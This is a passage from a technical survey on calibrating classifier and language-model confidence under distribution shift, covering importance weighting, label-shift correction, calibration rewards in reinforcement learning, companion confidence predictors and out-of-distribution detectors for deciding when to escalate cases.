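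An ECE of 25% is still poor. Part of that error is noise, since each test used only 24 answers in four bins, and even a perfectly calibrated judge could easily score over 10% with so few answers. Temperature scaling is also limited in two-class problems because it can move a confidence towards 50% but never past it. If a judge gives 90% confidence to answers that are right only 30% of the time, no temperature can bring that confidence below 50%. Platt scaling can, because it also shifts all the scores up or down, but it has two parameters to fit instead of one.

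An operator could instead use the labels to check whether the old calibration still holds. Afrin and Shihab derived a test that compares accuracy on the two tasks and raises an alarm only when the difference is large enough to guarantee a calibration error above 10 points. Even with 1,024 labels, the test caught just 13% of the failures, because the guarantee has to allow for the worst plausible sampling error. A small number of labels is better used for refitting.

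### Weighting the old data

Unlabelled cases are usually much cheaper. Importance weighting uses them to make the old labelled data resemble the new setting, by giving each old case the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Cases that are more common in the new setting count for more. Under covariate shift, the weighted average of any loss $\ell$ over the old data equals its ordinary average over the new data:

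$$E_q[\ell] = E_p[w(x)\,\ell].$$

In the earlier example, the model got all the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones right, and the share of hard cases rose from 50% to 90%. The weights are therefore 0.2 for easy cases and 1.8 for hard ones. The weighted accuracy is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.6 = 0.64$, which equals the accuracy in the new setting.

Nobody knows $q(x)$ and $p(x)$ for photographs or text, so developers train another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability $c$ of being new, the input's weight is $c/(1-c)$. An input judged 90% likely to be new gets a weight of 9. CPCS and TransCal then fit a temperature to the weighted data. Salvador and colleagues note that both methods need access to the model's internal features and must recompute the weights for every new shift.

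The trouble starts when the two settings barely overlap. Suppose that of 1,000 labelled cases, ten resemble the new setting and get a weight of 50, while the other 990 get 0.5. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) measures the damage by the effective sample size:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{995^2}{25{,}247.5} \approx 39$$

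The 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 39. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the effective sample size rises to about 600, but the weights then correct for only part of the shift. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) points out that if the new setting contains inputs with no counterpart in the old data, the weight is undefined because $p(x)$ is zero.

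Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, tested a shift with little overlap. They trained three networks on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The table shows the ECE.

| Recalibration | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | DenseNet40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 68% | 81% |
| Temperature scaling on the old data | 61% | 68% | 77% |
| TransCal (importance weighting) | 64% | 59% | 73% |
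| Expectation consistency loss (ECL) | 22% | 37% | 38% |
| Recalibration with new labels | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Importance weighting hardly helped. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), which introduced CPCS, had reported the same problem in the shift from handwritten digits to house numbers. Most weights were close to zero and they varied greatly between runs, so the result depended on a few examples.

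Dong and colleagues proved that a covariate shift leaves calibration unchanged exactly when, at each confidence level, the average true probability is the same in both settings. Their method, ECL, trains the network to bring those averages together rather than to match the whole distribution of inputs. It did much better than importance weighting here. It still did far worse than using new labels, probably because it estimates the true probabilities with an extra output layer trained on the old data.

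Even perfect calibration wouldn't have made these networks useful on house numbers. If DenseNet40 was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 81% means it was right at most 19% of the time, so with calibrated confidence it would have escalated nearly everything.

In Afrin and Shihab's experiment, importance weighting changed almost nothing. Their classifier separated old tasks from new ones almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. All the old questions looked about equally unlike the new ones, so they got nearly equal weights after rescaling. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which can look like a good result but here only reflected the nearly equal weights. Their code wasn't at fault, because in an artificial test with enough overlap it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as the true weights did.

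Unlabelled data can't reveal a concept shift, and Afrin and Shihab calculated how large the resulting calibration error can be. If a model could be right either 25% or 75% of the time on the same inputs, any recalibration method without new labels must give the same confidence in both cases, so that confidence is off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one case.

### Changed class frequencies

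Label shift has a simple correction if the new class frequencies are known. Multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\dfrac{q(y)}{p(y)}}{\sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\dfrac{q(k)}{p(k)}}$$

In the earlier pneumonia example, 10% of patients have the disease in summer and 30% in winter, and a model is 95% confident that a patient is healthy. The corrected score for "healthy" is $0.95 \times 0.7/0.9 = 0.739$, and for "pneumonia" it is $0.05 \times 0.3/0.1 = 0.15$. After the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, the model is 83% confident that the patient is healthy, matching the calculation from Bayes' rule.

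Unlabelled films are enough to estimate the new frequencies. Suppose the model flags 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of healthy ones. Label shift doesn't change those rates, so if the model flags 31% of all patients in winter, the share $\pi$ with pneumonia must satisfy $0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.31$. This gives $\pi = 30\%$.

The correction requires well-calibrated probabilities, which most classifiers don't provide, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). It can also magnify an existing error. If the summer probability should have been 90% instead of 95%, the correct winter probability is 70%, not 83%, so a 5-point error becomes a 13-point error.

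The assumption that only the frequencies change is also strong. When Afrin and Shihab simulated a pure label shift, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and knowing the true frequencies would have improved it to 0.173. A real change of task also changes what right and wrong answers look like, and there the correction was the only method in the table that was worse on average than doing nothing.

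### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator who knew the model's accuracy on the new data could raise the temperature until average confidence matched it. Several methods estimate that accuracy without labels. One of them, average thresholded confidence, sets a cut-off so that the share of old cases with confidence below it equals the model's error rate on the old data. If the model was wrong on 10% of the old cases, and 10% of all the old cases had confidence below 72%, the cut-off is 72%. If 25% of the new cases fall below 72%, the estimated error rate on the new data is 25%. Kirsch and Gal point out that this estimate gets worse as the shift grows, because the cut-off comes from the old data.

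Other methods estimate the error rate from how often separately trained networks disagree. As noted earlier, this gives the right error rate only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Suppose 80% of the networks in a large ensemble vote for class A on certain inputs and 20% vote for B. Two networks chosen at random disagree $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of the time. If A is right for 80% of these inputs and B for the rest, a random network is also wrong 32% of the time. If, after a shift, A is right for only 60% of the inputs with this vote split, the error rate rises to $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 44\%$, while disagreement stays at 32%.

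Kirsch and Gal showed that the expected disagreement is the error rate the ensemble predicts for itself. In their experiments with 25 networks, however, actual error still rose almost linearly with predicted error, so disagreement may show which cases are harder even when it gives the wrong error rate.

Some recalibration methods use confidence more loosely, to gauge how severe the shift is. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) fits one calibrator to the ordinary tuning set and another to a hard version of it, resampled to contain ten wrong answers for every right one. It then mixes the two, with the ordinary calibrator's share equal to the average confidence on the new data divided by the average confidence on the old. If average confidence falls from 80% to 60%, the mix is 75% ordinary and 25% hard. On black-and-white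 sketches of ImageNet objects, this reduced the ECE of temperature scaling from 15.8% to 10.4%.

Salvador and colleagues proposed surrogate adaptive calibration, which corrupts the labelled tuning images at several strengths and fits a temperature to each version. It then uses the temperature from the version on which the classifier's average confidence is closest to its average confidence on the new images.

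Both methods can fail if confidence barely changes under the shift. Su and colleagues found that confidence falls less on new subtypes than on corrupted images that are equally hard. A method that estimates the severity of a shift from confidence would therefore underestimate the shift to new subtypes and leave the model overconfident.

### No data from the new setting

A developer who knows nothing about the new setting can still prepare for it by tuning on artificially altered data. In a variant of their method, Salvador and colleagues fit a single temperature to all the corrupted versions of the data pooled together. Zou and colleagues tested a similar approach, called Perturbation, alongside their own. They added both to Spline, a recalibration method that fits a smooth curve. The table gives the ECE of a 152-layer network.

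| Test images | Spline alone | With adaptive ensemble | With Perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2, easiest version | 1.3% | 1.1% | 9.3% |
| ImageNet-V2, closest match to the original | 4.5% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Art and other renditions | 13.1% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Sketches | 19.6% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 45.4% | 31.1% | 32.4% |

Perturbation greatly improved calibration under strong shifts but worsened it under mild ones and on familiar photographs. The adaptive ensemble barely changed calibration on familiar photographs, because average confidence stays the same there and the ordinary calibrator gets nearly all the weight.

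Density-aware methods adjust the confidence for each input separately. *Density-Softmax*, by Bui and Liu (2024), estimates how common an input's internal features were in the training data, scales this density to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the raw scores by it before the softmax. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 normally give a confidence of 87%. With a density of 0.1, they become 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the confidence falls to 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. This works only if unfamiliar inputs produce features that were rare in training. In the satellite experiments, some networks' features hardly changed when clouds were present.

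Multicalibration, or calibration within many overlapping groups, protects against changes in the mixture of those groups. With $S$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, the average error in the new setting is $E_q[Y-S] = E_p[w(x)(Y-S)]$. Suppose the weight depends only on which groups a case belongs to, so that it is a sum of constants $c_g$, one for each group $g$ that contains the case. Then

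$$E_q[Y-S] = \sum_g c_g\, E_p\bigl[\mathbf{1}_g(x)\,(Y-S)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_g(x)$ is 1 if the case belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise. If the model is calibrated within every group, each term is zero whatever the constants are. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the new mixture in advance. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes this property as universal adaptability. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), multicalibrated models have performed about as well as standard reweighting, and often better.

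Multicalibration needs enough labels from the old setting to measure the model's accuracy in each group. It can't help with kinds of input that the old data didn't contain, and grouping by inputs alone doesn't protect against concept shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* extends multicalibration to groups defined by inputs and outcomes together, but notes that no single model can then be best for every new setting.

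### A test on real shifts

Developers usually test these methods on artificially corrupted photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues ran a much broader test of ten recalibration methods, using 420 models and eight image tasks with real shifts. In six of the tasks, the new images were chest X-rays, mammograms or eye photographs from different equipment, tissue slides with different staining, wildlife photographs from new places, or sketches in place of photographs. The other two tasks involved new subtypes of familiar classes.

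The most effective change for a single model, and one of the simplest, was to add photographs of textures to the tuning set and label each one as equally likely to belong to every class. These photographs had nothing to do with any of the tasks, but adding them improved calibration under shift for every recalibration method, even on medical images. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary tuning images gave a good balance between calibration on familiar data and on shifted data.

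Specialized methods offered little beyond this. An energy-based method designed for shifted data sets a separate temperature for each image and normally uses unrelated images in tuning. Ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well when tuned with the same images. Density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature based on an image's distance from the training data, clearly helped on mammograms, but it made some methods worse on tissue slides and had little effect on several other tasks.

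Temperature scaling applies one temperature to every image, so the texture photographs can only affect calibration by changing that temperature. They raise it, which lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. The benefit therefore comes from an offset towards underconfidence, of the kind described earlier. This also explains the trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found on five of the eight tasks, where calibration improved under shift but often worsened on familiar data.

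Changing the training had a similar effect. Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two tasks with new subtypes, it halved the ECE. After recalibration, no training method had a consistent advantage.

Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models, whatever the recalibration method. Fitting a temperature to each model before averaging always gave a lower ECE under shift than averaging first, but on five tasks it gave a higher ECE on familiar data. An offset probably explains this too. Averaging calibrated models lowers confidence where they disagree and usually raises accuracy, so the ensemble starts out underconfident, which counters the overconfidence that shift causes. Adding texture photographs as well often made ensembles worse, perhaps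 because the two offsets together were too large. Ensembles of individually calibrated pretrained models gave the best results overall.

The study didn't compare any of this with refitting on a few labels from the new setting. It measured calibration but not the resulting errors and escalations. Worse calibration on familiar data could be a serious drawback for an operator whose cases are mostly familiar. In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities, five points of underconfidence halved coverage.

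## Can language models learn calibration that carries over to new tasks?

A classifier usually does one job, so an operator can refit its temperature when the setting changes. A language model may get an algebra problem and a question about French history within the same minute, and one temperature rarely suits both. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared calibration methods on four open models, using general instructions for training and multiple-choice exam questions for testing. Temperature scaling lowered ECE for two models but raised it for the other two, in one case from 18% to 25%. Researchers have therefore tried to train the model itself to give better-calibrated confidence, or to train a separate predictor to estimate whether its answers are correct.

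### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the attempts that earned the most reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess therefore scores no lower than answering "I don't know", so this reward encourages guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out.

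Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the model state a confidence $c$ with each answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the reward as

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

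$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $c = p$, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. At $p = 0.7$, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while 50% gives 0.45 and 100% gives 0.40. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gets more reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for correctness, it could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0%.

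The square in the penalty is essential. If the penalty were just the distance between $c$ and $z$, its expected value at $p = 0.7$ would be $0.7 - 0.4c$, which is lowest at $c = 1$, so the best policy would be to state 100%.

This argument covers only the training questions. The reward does not determine what confidence the model will state on a new kind of question. The model also learns only from the confidences it happens to state during training, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* notes. A model that nearly always writes 95% has little chance to learn that 60% would have earned a higher reward.

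### From maths to other questions

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two Cohere models on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They had the models state their confidence before thinking and again after answering, and trained the first estimate for capability calibration and the second for response calibration.

They also reran RLCR under the same conditions. The table gives ECE and AUROC for the confidence the models stated after answering. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, TriviaQA contains trivia, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that both models nearly always got wrong.

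| Test set | Accuracy with CALIBER | Reward for correctness only | RLCR | CALIBER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **7 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Maths | 78% | 21%, 0.50 | 9%, 0.75 | 3%, 0.81 |
| GPQA | 38% | 61%, 0.50 | 15%, 0.60 | 9%, 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 32%, 0.67 | 16%, 0.81 | 8%, 0.81 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 79%, 0.63 | 55%, 0.66 | 30%, 0.67 |
| **30 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Maths | 82% | 16%, 0.53 | 3%, 0.81 | 2%, 0.80 |
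| GPQA | 58% | 40%, 0.50 | 13%, 0.62 | 2.5%, 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 42%, 0.51 | 14%, 0.81 | 11%, 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 94%, 0.51 | 44%, 0.67 | 40%, 0.67 |

Calibration training on maths clearly helped on the other subjects. On GPQA, though, the smaller model seems to have learned only to be less confident overall. Its AUROC was 0.58 before this reinforcement learning and 0.59 after CALIBER, and its Brier score of 0.246 was slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by always stating 38% confidence. The larger model learned to rank its GPQA answers better, but RLCR cut its accuracy on GPQA to 43%, compared with 60% after training with a reward for correctness alone.

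SimpleQA was much harder. With CALIBER, the smaller model's Brier score was 0.163, worse than the 0.05 it would have scored by always stating 0% confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for accuracy conflicts with training for lower calibration error, and their method, DCPO, separates the two goals. On SimpleQA, a simplified DCPO gave the larger model a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER did (37% against 40%) but worse discrimination, with an AUROC of only 0.60. CALIBER would be the better choice for an operator with enough labelled cases to recalibrate.

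A low ECE on familiar data can be misleading. One of the other methods, which asked the larger model for its confidence only before thinking, reached an ECE of 2.3% on maths, but its AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Its accuracy and ECE on the four test sets imply an average confidence of about 80% on each, which was close to its 83% accuracy on maths but far above its 5% accuracy on SimpleQA.

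Finlay and colleagues also swapped CALIBER's two targets. For the smaller model, the swap made little difference on maths, where the ECE was 2.8% without it and 2.4% with it. On SimpleQA, the swap raised the ECE from 30% to 53%. They suggest that predicting success from the question alone teaches the model to recognize difficult subjects and formats, but they haven't tested this explanation directly.

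### Training against overconfidence

Jin and colleagues' own method, CALM, changes the model's token probabilities instead of its stated confidence. It uses bilevel optimization, which nests one optimization inside another. The inner one trains the model to give the right answers. The outer one, which needs no labels, adjusts a scale and a shift for each token in the vocabulary so that the model spreads its probability more evenly on held-out questions.

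After training on general instructions, CALM lowered the ECE of all four models on the exam questions. But Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped from 60% to 52%, and the ECE of Mistral and Llama-3.1 varied considerably between training runs. The gains were smaller when the models trained on one set of free-form factual questions and were tested on another. Their average calibration error fell from 8.5% to 6.7%.

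CALM's poor calibration on familiar data suggests caution about its benefit under shift. When Llama-3.1 and Mistral trained on the exam questions, CALM left them with an ECE of 17.5% and 25.3%, worse than the 10.5% and 8.2% they had after training on general instructions. Temperature scaling on the exam questions reached 2.2% and 5.6%. CALM's outer step lowers confidence regardless of how often the model is right, so part of its benefit under shift probably comes from the kind of offset that helped image classifiers in the last section.

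Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that calibration is best early in fine-tuning, and that further training adds little accuracy but a lot of confidence. Their method saves an early version of the model and penalizes the final model for moving away from that version's predictions. Llama3-8B fine-tuned this way on easy school science questions had an ECE of 9% on harder ones, compared with 18% after ordinary fine-tuning, though its accuracy was about two points lower.

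### Agreement between answers

How often a model repeats an answer can also provide a calibration signal when the correct answer is unknown. An answer the model gives every time is more likely to be right than one it gives half the time. Measuring this for each new question would require generating many answers, so *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) measures it in advance on unlabelled questions.

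The model answers each of these questions twice, and the researchers record whether the two answers agree. One comparison is weak evidence about a question, but averages over many questions are informative. Suppose the model gives about 90% token probability to its answers on 100 questions, and its second answer agrees on 70 of them. The method would turn a token probability of 90% into a confidence of 70%. In practice, it fits a rising step function to all the comparisons. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once. A more elaborate version trains a small predictor to estimate agreement from the model's activations, then recalibrates the predictor's output in the same way.

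Write $C$ for the resulting confidence, $S$ for the rate at which new answers would agree with the given one, and $Z$ for whether the answer is right. Then

$$\bigl|E[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|E[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|E[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|.$$

Zollo and colleagues prove that the first term on the right shrinks to zero on average as the number of unlabelled questions grows. The last term is not guaranteed to shrink. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, the method tends to report 90% confidence in it, much like an ensemble whose members all make the same mistake.

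The proof also requires the unlabelled questions to come from the same distribution as the questions the model answers in use, so it doesn't apply under distribution shift. Zollo and colleagues tested such shifts by moving between groups of languages, between two sets of maths problems, and among three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. The table gives the average ECE.

| Shift | Raw token probability | Recalibrated token probability | Recalibrated predictor of agreement | 100 answers to every new question |
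| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Languages | 13.5% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Maths sets | 10.1% | 14.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Other question sets | 29.0% | 18.0% | 15.7% | 14.1% |

Recalibrated token probability had the lowest ECE of the label-free methods on familiar data, at 6.9%, compared with 8.3% for the predictor of agreement. But when the recalibration was transferred from one maths set to another, it was worse than no recalibration. The predictor helped in all three tests, though only slightly on maths.

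Since the method needs no labels, an operator could refit it on questions collected from the new setting. This would restore the guarantee about agreement, but it would not show whether the answers the model gives consistently are correct.

### A companion trained alongside the model

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small companion network, rather than the model itself, to estimate confidence. The method, CoCal, trains the companion on the activations from every attempt the model makes during reinforcement learning and on whether each attempt succeeded. The companion's updates don't change the model. The companion is a kind of probe, but its training data include the mistakes of earlier, weaker versions of the model.

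This avoids a loss of accuracy that Ni and colleagues found when they reran RLCR and DCPO on Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems was 64% with ordinary training, 54% with RLCR and 59% with DCPO. Finlay and colleagues found that RLCR barely reduced accuracy on maths, so the loss appears to depend on the model and the details of training. RLCR's confidences were also extreme. On one maths contest, more than 99% of them fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, so thresholds of 20% and 80% would have escalated nearly the same answers.

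CoCal's calibration carried over from maths to factual questions better than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones did. In the version that also accounts for how often the model solves each question, the ECE was 10.3% on maths and 10.4% on five sets of factual questions, but the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The model's average token probability, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.72 on the same factual questions, although its ECE was 56%. CoCal therefore mainly corrected the level of confidence. For ranking alone, comparing ten answers to each question worked slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.74.

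Training on the mistakes of earlier versions may have helped. A companion trained on the same number of samples, all of them attempts by the finished model, had an ECE of 18% and an AUROC of 0.65 on the factual questions. The two sets of attempts also differed in other ways, so the mistakes may not be the whole explanation.

Transfer weakened when the model changed. Ni and colleagues applied companions from ordinary training to models trained with RLCR or DCPO. The companions improved confidence at every stage of DCPO training, but for RLCR they did so reliably only at the earliest stage tested. RLCR probably alters the model's activations, which the companion reads, more than DCPO does. Developers should therefore retest a companion after updating its model.

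### Where transfer failed

Predictions made before the model answers seem to carry over less well to new tasks. When CoCal's companion could read only the activations for the question, its ECE was 12% on maths but 27% on factual questions.

Kale reports that calibration failed to carry over to a new dataset from the same domain. His method, future confidence distillation, trains a probe on the activations after an answer, then trains a second predictor to estimate that probe's output from the activations before the answer. With 500 training examples, the second predictor had an average ECE of about 27% on the new dataset, compared with 31% for an ordinary probe on the same early activations.

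The advantage disappeared in transfer between domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics. Kale tried seven training sizes, and the distilled predictor beat the ordinary probe at only three. Its ECE stayed between 56% and 63% and did not steadily improve with more examples. Kale capped the shares of right and wrong answers at 65% each, so a constant confidence of 50% would have had an ECE of at most about 15%.

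CoCal did carry over between domains, but its companion was trained on up to 245,760 attempts and was normally given the answer as well as the question. Kale's predictor was trained on at most 500 examples and was not given an answer. Either difference could explain why Kale's predictor did not carry over.

### How new were the new tasks?

The next table puts the results on one scale. In each pair, the first figure is for a comparison method without the calibration technique, and the second is for the technique. The comparison method is stated confidence for RLCR, CALIBER and CoCal, an ordinary early probe for distillation, and the model's own token probabilities for the rest. Each average covers all the test sets or models in its row.

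| Study | Method | Trained on | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finlay and colleagues, larger model | RLCR | Maths | GPQA, TriviaQA, SimpleQA | 59% → 24% | 0.51 → 0.70 |
| Finlay and colleagues, larger model | CALIBER | Maths | GPQA, TriviaQA, SimpleQA | 59% → 18% | 0.51 → 0.75 |
| Ni and colleagues | RLCR | Maths | Five factual sets | 61% → 35% | 0.61 → 0.67 |
| Ni and colleagues | CoCal | Maths | Five factual sets | 61% → 10% | 0.61 → 0.73 |
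| Zollo and colleagues | Predictor of agreement | One question set | Another question set | 29% → 16% | – |
| Jin and colleagues | CALM | General instructions | Exam questions | 17% → 8% | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Early version as guide | Easy science questions | Three other multiple-choice sets | 17% → 8% | – |
| Kale | Distillation, 500 examples | One domain | Another domain | 60% → 56% | – |

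Moving from maths to factual questions changes both the subject and the answer format, but this change was new only to the calibration training. The models had already learned a great deal of general knowledge from ordinary text, and TriviaQA has been public since 2017. The tests by Zollo and Xie and their colleagues involved a smaller shift, since they mostly replaced one set of questions with another of a similar kind. SimpleQA comes closest to the situation where escalation matters most, because the models lacked the knowledge to answer. The lowest ECE any method achieved on SimpleQA was 30%.

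None of these tests involved actions. Ma and colleagues included code generation, but a program is still an answer that someone can check before using it. Finlay and colleagues leave tool use and multi-turn conversations to future work, and Kale's experiments also exclude tool use and agents. The nearest evidence on decisions is the fine-tuned escalation rule described earlier, which carried over to a new subject but relied on a prompt that stated how accurate predictions would be.

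## Can detecting unfamiliar inputs trigger escalation instead?

The remedies so far are meant to improve a system's estimate of whether it is right. An out-of-distribution detector instead measures how closely an input resembles the source data. The system can then escalate any input that is too unfamiliar, however confident it is in its answer.

### How detectors work

The simplest detector treats a low softmax confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. This adds nothing to an ordinary escalation threshold, because it is the same signal. The energy score uses the raw class scores instead:

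$$\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Class scores of 4, 2 and 0 give a softmax confidence of 87%, and so do scores of 14, 12 and 10. The energy score is about 4.1 for the first set and 14.1 for the second. A low energy score suggests that no class fits the input well.

Distance-based detectors use features, the numbers that a network computes just before its class scores. The Mahalanobis detector stores the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and measures how far a new input's features $f$ are from the nearest average:

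$$\min_c\,(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within a class, so a deviation counts more in a direction where training examples differ little. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the closest training examples. Density-based detectors use a separately trained model of the inputs and flag any input to which it assigns low probability, but these models sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to familiar data.

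Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. A softmax detector flags an ordinary photograph if its class is ambiguous, and it misses an airplane that a cat-dog classifier labels a dog with high confidence. Detectors that measure distance in feature space have a similar weakness, because a network learns only the features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses feature distance, had an AUROC of only 0.537, meaning a 53.7% chance of ranking a familiar input as more familiar than an unfamiliar one.

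Far inputs are usually easier to detect because they differ from the training data in more ways, so at least one difference is likely to show up in the features. For near inputs, the detector may depend on a few fine details. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average in ImageNet networks. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so to choose the directions, a developer would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

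Researchers also disagree about which inputs count as near the training data. For ImageNet classifiers, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists iNaturalist's wildlife photographs as near, while *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) lists them as far. Good results on "near" inputs in one paper may therefore be comparable to results on "far" inputs in another.

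### Most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar. A detector catches 95% of these and misfires on 5% of the familiar ones.

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 16% of the alarms are for cases that are actually unfamiliar. Whether the detector is still worth using depends on how much worse an error is than an escalation. If the model is wrong on every unfamiliar case and right on every familiar one, the detector prevents 95 errors with 590 escalations, which is worthwhile if an error is more than 6.2 times as bad as an escalation. If the model is instead right on half of the unfamiliar cases, that threshold rises to 12.4. Under the earlier assumption that an error is 10 times as bad as an escalation, the detector would be worth using in the first situation but not in the second.

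FPR@95, a common benchmark measure, is the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. At that threshold, even a detector with a perfect benchmark score would raise 495 false alarms here. Setting the threshold to accept 99% of familiar inputs would cut the false alarms to 99, but an imperfect detector would usually miss more unfamiliar inputs.

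### Unfamiliar doesn't mean wrong

Even a detector with no false alarms would leave many errors. If the model is wrong on 3% of the 9,900 familiar cases, 297 errors remain after the system escalates all 100 unfamiliar ones. Some escalations would also be unnecessary, because a model may still recognize a cat in an unusually dark photograph. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a detection benchmark, therefore includes a test in which detectors should flag new classes but accept altered images of known ones.

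Liang and colleagues study the problem an operator faces, which they call generalized selective classification. The system has to reject likely errors of every kind, whether on familiar inputs, altered inputs or new classes. Their confidence margin is the difference between the two highest raw class scores. They compared it with softmax confidence and several detectors on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and shifted images. The table shows selective risk for the image model EVA, averaged over all coverage levels up to 10%.

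| Score | Familiar images | With corrupted images | With new classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence margin | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Softmax | 3.2% | 4.5% | 13.1% |
| Energy | 8.1% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

With new classes included, the model was wrong on about 34% of all images, so the energy score's 27.3% is only slightly better than choosing images at random. The nearest-neighbour detector did almost as well as the margin in this test, but worse than the margin on familiar images at higher coverage. Liang and colleagues also gave the detector an advantage by choosing the number of neighbours that produced the best results.

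On wildlife photographs that included new locations, softmax had a slightly lower risk than the margin over the same coverage range (1.4% against 1.8%). The energy score again did badly, at 36%.

Heng and Soh derive a score that uses familiarity only as far as it helps to predict errors. Let $p_c(x)$ be how common an input like $x$ is among the model's right answers, and $p_w(x)$ how common it is among its wrong ones. The best score for choosing which cases to escalate is

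$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

The system can escalate when the ratio of an input's share of the right answers to its share of the wrong ones falls below a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule that escalates the same share of right answers lets fewer wrong ones through. Suppose a rare kind of input makes up 0.1% of the right answers and 0.01% of the wrong ones. A density-based detector might flag it because it is rare, but the ratio is 10, so the system should probably act alone.

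Nobody knows these densities exactly, so Heng and Soh divide the labelled training examples into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, then compare a new input's distance to each group. They tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using ImageNet and six shifted versions of it. Selective risk averaged over all coverage levels fell from 9.8% to 5.9% for nearest neighbours and from 11.3% to 6.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. It was 5.7% with the margin alone, and combining the margin with the new nearest-neighbour score lowered it to 5.0%. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit from the margin, which needs no stored examples.

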